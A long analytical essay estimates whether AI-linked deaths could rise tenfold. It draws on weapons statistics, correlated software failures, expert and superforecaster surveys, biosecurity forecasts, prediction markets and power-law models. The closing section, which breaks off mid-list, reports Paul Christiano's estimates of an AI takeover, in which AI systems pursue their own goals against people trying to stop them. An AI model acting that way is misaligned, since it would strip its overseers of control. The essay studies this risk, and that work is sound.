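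If homicides rose in proportion to gun ownership, the elasticity would be 1, and doubling gun ownership would double homicides. With an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.3, doubling gun ownership would raise homicides by 7% to 23%. The whole effect was on gun homicides, which make up roughly two thirds of US homicides, so the elasticity for those alone would be up to about 0.45. Violence may also lead people to buy guns, which would make these estimates too high and put the true elasticity even further below 1.

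More weapons seem to cause more deaths, but deaths seem to rise far less than proportionally. The number of weapons does limit how many disasters are possible. A missile can be fired only once and can bring down at most one aircraft, so each one that Tarar's programme bought removed one possible disaster.

### Copies that cost almost nothing

Software has no such limit. Libya took more than a decade to import its missiles, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Buying copies back would be pointless, because if a government destroyed 5,000 of 18,000 copies of a dangerous program, the owners of the rest could replace them the same afternoon.

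A copy can kill, though, only through a body, a vehicle, a weapon or a person it persuades to act. The Foreign Service Journal (2024) cites the computer scientist Cal Newport's image of the most intelligent person on earth in a cage with a tiger, where intelligence won't be much help. This point is the best part of Tarar's argument. It fits the history of personal computers and also applies to driverless cars, since a company that wants ten times as many robotaxis has to build ten times as many cars.

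But AI can also use existing machines and people. An air force that adopts targeting software can hit more targets in a day without getting more bombs. In this case, the effects of weapons and software can't be separated, because deaths depend on both how many weapons an army has and how quickly software lets it use them.

A chatbot needs even less equipment, because its users already own phones and the person it persuades carries out any physical act. ChatGPT went from no users to more than 800 million a week in about three years, faster than any arsenal has ever grown. The link to death is tenuous for nearly all of those users, as Tarar would expect, but with so many of them it could still add hundreds of deaths a year.

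### A million devices and one shared flaw

Copies of a program also share its flaws. This may not change the average number of deaths, but it can greatly increase the risk of a disaster.

Imagine a million identical medical devices. In the first version of the example, each device has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing its user in a given year. The average is

*1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 death a year*

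In the second version, the devices work perfectly unless something triggers a flaw in their shared software. This has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, and if it does, every device kills its user. The average is again one death a year, because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths works out to one.

There are also cases in between. Suppose the devices run 1,000 different programs, each on 1,000 devices, and each program has its own one-in-a-million flaw:

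| A million devices | Chance of any deaths in a year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 63% | Nearly always 1 to 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 programs, each with its own flaw | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| One program with one flaw | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 1 |

If faults are independent, the chance of even ten deaths in one year is about one in nine million, and the chance of a million is negligible.

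The size of the yearly swings depends on how strongly the failures are correlated:

*variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]*

*N* is the number of devices, *p* is the chance that any one of them kills, and ρ is the correlation between two devices, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of deaths typically falls from the average. It is 1 death with independent faults and 1,000 with a single shared flaw. A correlation of only 0.001, which would be very hard to notice in testing, raises it to about 32.

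A safety record can be misleading here. Over ten years, the devices with independent faults would have about a one-in-22,000 chance of causing no deaths, while those with the shared flaw would have a 99.999% chance. A regulator who compared the two records would almost certainly prefer the devices with the shared flaw, even though they could kill a million people.

Real products fall somewhere in between, because something has to set off a flaw in every copy at nearly the same time. An update, a particular date or an attacker can do that. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update had nothing to do with AI, but a faulty update to an AI system could spread the same way.

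A chatbot that tends to agree with people's delusions will do so in every country, but its users get into crises at different times. The deaths would come steadily, so a flaw of this kind raises the average number of deaths per year more than it raises the risk of a sudden disaster.

Weapons can have shared flaws too. Libya's missiles were nearly all of the same type and about the same age, so they deteriorated at about the same time, which probably saved lives.

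### How quickly a fix can spread

Shared software also has an advantage over weapons, which is that its maker can fix every copy at once. Nobody can recall a faulty missile from a militia. How much a fix helps depends on how fast the flaw kills:

*deaths from a flaw = deaths per day × days until the fix takes effect*

In the example of the shared flaw, suppose the devices killed 10,000 people a day for 100 days instead of a million people at once. If the maker fixed the flaw after one day, only 10,000 people would die, and the average would fall from one death a year to 0.01. If all the devices failed within the same minute, a fix would come too late to save anyone.

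In practice, it often takes time to notice the problem or deliver the fix. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the Scud missile struck, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't receive a fix over the internet, so staff had to repair them by hand.

Faults are also harder to fix reliably in neural networks. Once the physicist in Texas could trigger the Therac-25's fault at will, engineers could look for the lines of code behind it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and engineers can't find the one that makes it agree with a delusion. They have to retrain the model and test it again, which usually reduces the problem without eliminating it. OpenAI's 2025 update and other safeguards cut unsatisfactory replies about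 suicide by an estimated 65%, leaving about a third of them. This difference from most earlier software weakens Tarar's claim that AI raises no novel safety questions.

Developers also can't fix models that other people have downloaded. If a company publishes a model's weights and later finds that the model gives dangerous advice, it can release a better version, but it can't make anyone switch. People can copy the old version without limit, like other software, and keep it indefinitely, like a weapon.

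### Does slow adoption limit the harm?

The commenter who predicted the rise acknowledged that AI might be kept out of life-critical work. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much, and as gradually, as electricity or the internet did. Researchers can invent a better method in months, but organisations then have to turn it into a product, test it and change how their staff work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this takes longest where mistakes can kill, because regulators and customers demand evidence of safety.

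One of their examples is software from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that it is hard to get AI to work safely in hospitals, and that adoption will therefore be slow. But hundreds of US hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers published those results.

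The strongest reply to them is that adoption is slow only if someone can slow it down. A hospital that wants an AI system to adjust patients' epilepsy drugs has to satisfy lawyers, doctors and perhaps a regulator. But Bowen Wan could use ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for a life-critical purpose without any institution's approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the number of people who use AI can overstate how much they use it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Such light use is a good reason to doubt claims of a sudden economic transformation. It is less reassuring about deaths, because a few vulnerable people may use a chatbot for hours every day even if the average person rarely does.

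How AI has spread by 2026 depends a lot on who makes the decision:

| Use | Who decides to adopt it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Companies, with permission from regulators | Waymo drives about 0.006% of US miles |
| Chatbots for personal and medical advice | Each user | More than a billion people use AI |
| Targeting software | Armies | Every US combatant command uses Maven |

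Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits driverless cars well, but not chatbots or military targeting, although they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. That is a big omission for an estimate of deaths, because war accounts for most of the baseline for 2025 and 2026, even in the low count.

Deaths could also rise greatly even if adoption is slow. Suppose driverless cars took 40 years to go from 0.006% of US miles to 60%, which is a 10,000-fold increase, or tenfold every decade. If the cars' safety didn't change, deaths in their crashes would rise at the same rate. A slow rollout would give developers time to make the cars safer, but to keep deaths constant, the death rate per mile would have to fall to a ten-thousandth of its starting level, which seems unachievable.

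### Who has to prove what

Many fields already have strict safety rules. An aircraft maker has to show regulators that a new plane is safe before it can carry passengers, and a drug company has to run trials before it can sell a drug. When software can kill, the burden of proof often falls on the seller. General-purpose chatbots face no comparable test before they give advice about medication. Tarar demands that other people justify special treatment for AI, but treating chatbots like every other system that does the same job would mean asking developers for more proof.

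Both sides of the exchange needed better evidence about misuse. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry write that it's often unclear whether people misjudge the likelihood and severity of malicious uses of AI. They suggest asking whether a system could be used for a given purpose, how well it would perform, and whether anyone uses it that way.

Libya's missiles show why all three answers matter. In 2011 it was plausible that someone would use them to shoot down an airliner, but most were old and unreliable, and nobody is known to have done so. AI help with biological weapons is at a similar stage. An attack using such help is plausible, but models that do well in on-screen tests have helped novices little in a laboratory, and there are no known attacks. People already use targeting software and chatbots in ways linked to deaths, and the dispute is about how many of those deaths AI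 caused.

Tarar was right that software needs a connection to the physical world before it can kill, and that the number of copies alone is a poor predictor of the death toll. His comparison with weapons is weaker, because deaths from missiles and guns don't rise in proportion to their number, and AI can speed up the use of existing weapons or reach a billion people without new hardware. The second commenter was right that people misuse new technologies to kill, and The Foreign Service Journal likewise expects AI to be used in many illicit activities. But we can't predict the number of deaths from that pattern. Shoulder-fired missiles have killed more than 1,000 people on civilian aircraft, yet their use against airliners fell from 29 attacks in the 1990s to none in the decade after 2007.

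## What experts and forecasters predict

We can't project AI deaths by extending a growth rate from the history of weapons or software, so researchers have asked people to estimate the danger. They usually ask for the chance that a disaster of a certain size will happen by a certain date. A tenfold rise would be a rise in deaths per year, which they rarely ask about, so we have to work out what each forecast implies for that number.

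### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The broadest recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave of questions, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about major harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%.

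If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by the overall chances gives rough odds for each date:

| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

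The forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. In the baseline for 2025 and 2026, by contrast, war accounts for most of the deaths and infrastructure for none.

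The forecast also seems to rest on a strict definition of "AI-driven". Eleven weeks before the survey opened, US forces using Maven bombed the school in Minab and killed at least 157 people. Someone who thought AI drove that strike would presumably expect another like it well before 2050 and answer close to 100%.

The experts also answered a question about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered it for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

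| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk by five over the longer periods and by about 12 by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would occur and lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

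For comparison, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk from each expert's forecasts. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

### Deaths that AI might prevent

A week after that survey closed, LEAP began a wave about AI's benefits, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

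The difference is 1.15 million lives a year, far more than AI appears to be taking now. If the high count of about 13,000 deaths a year rose a hundredfold, to 1.3 million, the lives saved from these three diseases alone would nearly offset the deaths. If the low count of about 50 rose a hundredfold, to 5,000, AI would save 230 people for each one it killed.

This forecast covers net deaths, so it doesn't show whether gross deaths will rise. It also depends on a long chain of events outside AI. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems are the main reasons people still die of these diseases. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty.

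The median expert also expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, up from 79 today. The rapid-progress scenario therefore has both the largest benefits and the highest risk of catastrophe.

### Why the Delphi study is not a forecast of deaths

The most alarming numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

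For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and companies do nothing new about AI, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. These were the five they rated most severe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% range |
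|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The 21.5% in the first row is the estimated chance that AI causes harm at the catastrophic level by 2030, not the chance that it kills a million people. Harm reaches that level if it involves more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

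The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called the question "severely flawed" because lost wages alone can amount to a serious harm. The panellist gave the example of 200 graphic designers who each lose a $50,000 job for a year. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

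Fraud could also reach the threshold. People reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion, though AI would be responsible for only part of it. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already caused more damage than that in a year.

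The experts did not say which kind of harm they had in mind, so nobody can work out the chance of a million deaths from their answers. Many were probably thinking of harm to democracy or financial losses, rather than deaths, when they answered about false information or the concentration of power.

The level below catastrophic, "severe" harm, is no more useful for measuring a tenfold rise. It covers about 100 to a million deaths, so deaths could rise from 500 to 5,000 and then to 50,000 without leaving it.

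The 18 risks can't be added up either. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because the risks are likely to be correlated. For example, one AI-designed weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. At the other extreme, if the smaller risks led to catastrophe only when the largest one did, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be the same as the largest risk's, 21.5%.

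The panel may also have been too pessimistic. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they rated only the risks they worked on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than trained forecasters. They defend the results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows a difference of up to tenfold.

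The study is more useful for showing what the experts think would help. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 12% for both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and to 7% for competition between developers or states. The survey didn't specify the precautions, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

### AI and human-caused epidemics

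A 2025 study asked about deaths and nothing else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised this estimate under various assumptions about AI:

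| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their best models' weights private and stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions with prompts. Governments would also require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

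In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the 0.3% baseline without safeguards and 0.1 points with them. By the experts' estimate, safeguards reduce AI's contribution almost tenfold, which makes policy about as important to the size of the risk as the models' abilities.

Another model, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a similar result for attacks by one person. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helps with planning and enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza.

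One of the conditions in the 2025 study had already been met when the results came out. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should have risen to 1.5%.

Later evidence, by contrast, led some forecasters to lower their estimates. Parry and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters around the time of the laboratory trial in which AI failed to help novices complete the core tasks. This version also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast for 2028 was 0.3% before they saw the results. Among the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

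The two groups included partly different kinds of experts and answered slightly different questions, so comparing their numbers doesn't cleanly show how opinion changed. But the fall makes sense, because a model that can answer a virologist's questions doesn't necessarily enable a novice to do a virologist's work, and the trial tested more directly whether novices could do such work with AI. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine that half of all participants with AI had succeeded, the median risk estimate rose to 1.3%, close to the experts' figure for the influenza scenario.

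The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Before the trial's results came out, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The higher estimates were at least 200 times the lower ones, a wider gap than a hundredfold rise.

### Prediction markets and their wording

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold, a market where people bet mostly with play money, both have questions about deaths from AI:

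| Question | Chance | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032 | 80% | 141 | Late 2025 |
| Metaculus: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032 | 40% | 41 | Late 2025 |
| Manifold: 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage by the end of 2030 | 71% | 71 | October 2025 |
| Manifold: 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | 73% | 6 | February 2026 |

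The 80% forecast is weaker support for a large rise in deaths than it appears, because Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* can resolve yes on a billion dollars in damage alone. That threshold is low. A bad update that grounded several airlines for a few days might be enough to meet it.

The rules of these questions exclude most of the ways AI is linked to deaths now. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares the questions, explains that a disaster counts only if the AI system behaved unexpectedly. It doesn't count if a human ordered it or caused it by negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. This would exclude an epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help, and probably the Minab strike, since commanders reportedly ignored warnings about the target.

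Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion. The harm has to follow directly from the AI's own decisions, actions or output. A fall in share prices doesn't count, nor does helping a human develop a weapon.

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* is the only one of the four questions that financial losses can't resolve. To resolve yes, it requires an official body or a major news organisation to report that an AI system was a primary cause of at least 1,000 deaths in one incident or a linked chain of incidents. Its creator later ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars can count toward the total as they accumulate over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

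Under that ruling, the market could resolve as a disaster even though fewer people were dying on the roads, provided someone blamed the AI for the crashes. In the earlier example in which driverless cars drive 10% of US miles, the 730 deaths a year would add up to 1,000 in under a year and a half. In any case, the 73% doesn't mean much, because only six people have bet, mostly with play money.

On the larger Metaculus question, forecasters give a 40% chance that an AI malfunction will kill 1,000 people or do $200 billion of damage before 2032. LEAP's thresholds are lower, at 50 deaths or $100 billion, yet its experts and superforecasters imply a chance of only 16% to 18% by 2031 and 31% to 35% by 2035. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because any malfunction that met the Metaculus thresholds would also meet LEAP's, so LEAP's event should be at least as likely.

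LEAP's figure is probably the better one, because two groups with different backgrounds gave nearly the same answer. The Metaculus estimate is much less stable. An earlier Metaculus listing shows it at 25% in December 2024, with individual forecasts mainly between 8% and 60%. It then rose to 40%, although only four more forecasters had joined the question.

If LEAP is right, deaths can also explain only a small part of the 80%. Any event that killed 100 people would meet LEAP's threshold of 50, so such events should account for no more than about 18 of the 80 percentage points. The rest would have to come from malfunctions that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill few people or none.

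Markets with few traders can also give inconsistent probabilities. LessWrong's comparison found that Manifold once gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people, but a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

### How well have these groups predicted AI?

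Nobody has a track record in predicting mass deaths from AI. Some Metaculus questions about AI disasters have closed, but they show very little about how accurate forecasters are. On dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), forecasters gave a 1% chance that people would blame such a disaster on AI-powered hacking by the end of 2024. No such disaster happened, but that would have been the most likely result even if the true chance had been 10%.

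There is more evidence about how well people predict AI's abilities. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 169 people's forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI advances that later occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

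The virology test fits this pattern, because AI matched the virologists years earlier than most participants had expected. More recently, LEAP's experts have begun to expect AI to affect the world more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 53% of the experts who answered twice thought AI would most likely be "technology of the century", up from 38% in the first wave.

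Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. They expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, and 5% did. So forecasters have tended to underestimate what models can do but, at least once, greatly overestimated what people could do with them. Because deaths depend on both, the two errors may partly cancel out in a forecast of deaths, but we have no way to know which is larger.

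The superforecasters' median prediction for the trial was 16%, which was more accurate than the virologists' 40%. This is a modest reason to prefer LEAP's superforecasters to the Delphi panel on questions about outcomes for people rather than benchmark results.

Individual forecasters also disagree widely, and many are unsure of their own views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its answers came from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. When Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the probability of an AI calamity, the answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One member's own estimate moved between 0.2% and 20%.

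The institute originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to LEAP's rapid scenario. Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. Someone who gave rapid progress a 23% chance could correctly answer 35% if they expected nearly all panellists to choose "rapid" when it came true and some to choose it even when it didn't. The institute corrected the wording but said the problem had little effect on its main findings.

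For the risk of catastrophe, the institute seems to be right. If we treat every world that isn't rapid as slow, the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 is

*0.23 × 5% + 0.77 × 1% = 1.9%*

With 35% instead of 23%, it is 2.4%. The difference is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters.

A commenter on titotal's post complained instead that even the slow scenario is too optimistic about progress. In that scenario, household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by 2030. The criticism may still be fair for robots, but it is weaker for mental work, since o3 had already matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test in April 2025.

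### Which forecasts bear on a tenfold rise

One way to test a forecast is to suppose that its event happens, kills exactly the minimum number of people, and comes on top of the present yearly toll. The table shows how many times larger that year's total would be than the baseline:

| Event | Deaths | Low baseline (50) | High baseline (13,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's harm event | 50 | 2 times | 1.004 times |
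| Smaller Metaculus and Manifold events | 100 | 3 times | 1.01 times |
| Larger Metaculus and Manifold events | 1,000 | 21 times | 1.08 times |
| Human-caused epidemic | 100,000 | 2,001 times | 8.7 times |
| Delphi catastrophe, if it is one of deaths | 1,000,000 | 20,001 times | 78 times |

The questions about 1,000 deaths are the most relevant to the low baseline, because a tenfold rise would mean 500 deaths a year, but they have the fewest forecasters. LEAP has much better forecasters, but the event it asks about could happen and only double the death toll, or could involve only property damage and leave the toll unchanged.

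From the high baseline, only the epidemic would cause a rise close to tenfold rather than one many times larger. The experts' highest estimate of its probability is only 1.5% a year, and AI would be responsible for only some of those epidemics. LEAP's forecast for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is relevant to both tenfold and hundredfold rises, because such a catastrophe would exceed a hundredfold rise from any baseline. But the forecast covers only the most extreme way either rise could happen.

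All of these would be sudden jumps, and the toll might fall back the following year. A lasting rise is more likely to come from ordinary use, which most of the questions don't cover. If chatbots, cars and targeting software together killed 500 people a year, a few at a time, deaths would be ten times the low baseline even if neither LEAP's event nor either Metaculus event happened. The chance of a tenfold rise could therefore be higher than the chances of those events.

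The hackathon team's projection of recorded incidents covers everyday harm, but it counts reports rather than deaths. Forecasters could instead predict the yearly number of deaths under a fixed counting rule, such as all deaths in which a court, coroner or safety investigator names an AI system as a cause. That would make it possible to measure a tenfold rise, although the count would depend on how hard officials looked.

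## How rare disasters change the expected death toll

Someone forecasting next year's deaths from AI can give the most likely number or the average over everything that might happen. The two are close for everyday deaths, but rare disasters can make the average orders of magnitude higher than the most likely number.

Suppose AI causes 50 deaths in an ordinary year, the low baseline, and also creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The disaster adds

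*0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year*

The average toll is then 1,050, or 21 times the baseline, but in 99 years out of 100 people would count only 50 deaths. There is a 90% chance of getting through a whole decade without the disaster, and it would take 69 years for the odds of at least one to reach even. A person who predicted no rise would probably look right for a long time. (Starting from the high baseline of 13,000, the same disaster raises the average by only 8%.)

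### Power laws

Real disasters come in many sizes, and researchers often describe the sizes with a power law. If *m* is the smallest event that the law covers, the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is

*(x/m)^(−a)*

The exponent *a* sets how quickly large events become rare. If *a* is 1, an event ten times as large is a tenth as likely. The average event kills *am*/(*a* − 1) people if *a* is above 1. If *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because large events don't become rare quickly enough to offset their size.

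The table uses an *m* of 10 deaths. The median is the size that half of all events exceed. In the columns with a cap, the death toll of any event larger than the cap is set to the cap.

| Exponent *a* | Median | Average, capped at 1,000 | Capped at 1 million | Capped at 8 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 16 | 31 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 47 | 78 | 97 | 110 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 56 | 125 | 215 | Infinite |
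| 0.5 | 40 | 190 | 6,300 | 566,000 | Infinite |

Lowering *a* from 1.4 to 1.1 triples the average but barely changes the median, so someone who had seen only a few typical events could hardly tell the two cases apart.

Even a long record can understate the average death toll. When *a* is 1.1, the deadliest 0.1% of events account for 53% of all deaths. A record of 100 events has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and it would then average about 51 deaths per event instead of 110.

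### Terrorist attacks and wars

Studies of violence usually report a different exponent, α, which describes the chance of exactly *x* deaths and equals *a* + 1. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young found an α close to 2 for attacks from 1968 to 2004. That puts *a* near 1, where the average is enormous or infinite.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a larger database and gives an exponent of 2.38 for attacks that killed at least 12 people, or an *a* of 1.38. The average such attack would then kill about 44 people. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) gives 2.4, plus or minus 0.2, for attacks that killed at least ten. That margin alone allows an average anywhere from 27 to 60 deaths.

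The power law explains why the worst attack was so much deadlier than the rest. The 9,101 deadly attacks in the database killed an average of 4.35 people each, while the attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749. The 2007 estimate implies about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the 547 attacks in the power-law range would be that deadly. Clauset and colleagues therefore argue that such attacks aren't statistical outliers. They also tested and rejected the log-normal, another heavy-tailed curve, but they didn't test every alternative.

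Earlier work puts α for wars at about 2, which is the border between a finite and an infinite average. Because the number of deaths can't be infinite, Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, cap it at the world's population. Using 2,000 years of conflicts, they found that the true average is considerably larger than the average of the recorded wars.

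The main dispute is whether large wars have become less likely since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the gaps between them, and a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls the gaps memoryless, meaning a long peace doesn't make the next war less likely. But *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that gaps between conflicts from the early 19th century to 2014 follow a power law, which would mean the chance of a new conflict falls as peace goes on. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) estimates that it would take nearly 100 more years to know whether the long peace since 1945 is more than luck. If seven decades are too short to settle this for war, a few years without an AI disaster are very weak evidence that the risk is low.

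Everyday AI deaths wouldn't help us estimate the size of future disasters, because the two have different causes. More cases of suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, for example, wouldn't improve an estimate of engineered epidemics. Seismologists can use small earthquakes to estimate large ones, as *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) explains, because the same physical process causes both.

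### An AI-assisted epidemic

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the route to a biological disaster in three stages: a model has dangerous capabilities, someone releases a pathogen, and people are injured or die. Chin classes this as deliberate misuse by humans.

In the influenza scenario from the 2025 forecasting study, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, or 0.1 points with safeguards. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, AI would add 950 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 100 with them.

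Most such epidemics would kill more than the minimum of 100,000 people. If their death tolls follow a power law with exponent *a*, from that minimum up to the world's population, the expected deaths without safeguards are about 3,300 a year when *a* is 1.4 and 7,400 when it is 1.1. Humans have caused too few large epidemics for anyone to measure *a*, so this part of the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, even if the experts' probability is exactly right.

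### Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates

The other main route to a very large death toll is humans losing control of AI systems. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes lectures that the researcher Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September. He defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people who want to stop them are powerless to do so. He thinks a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

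A few days later he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The two estimates are consistent, since even odds over three years work out to about 21% a year.

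Christiano gave several reasons:

- AI is improving very quickly. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.
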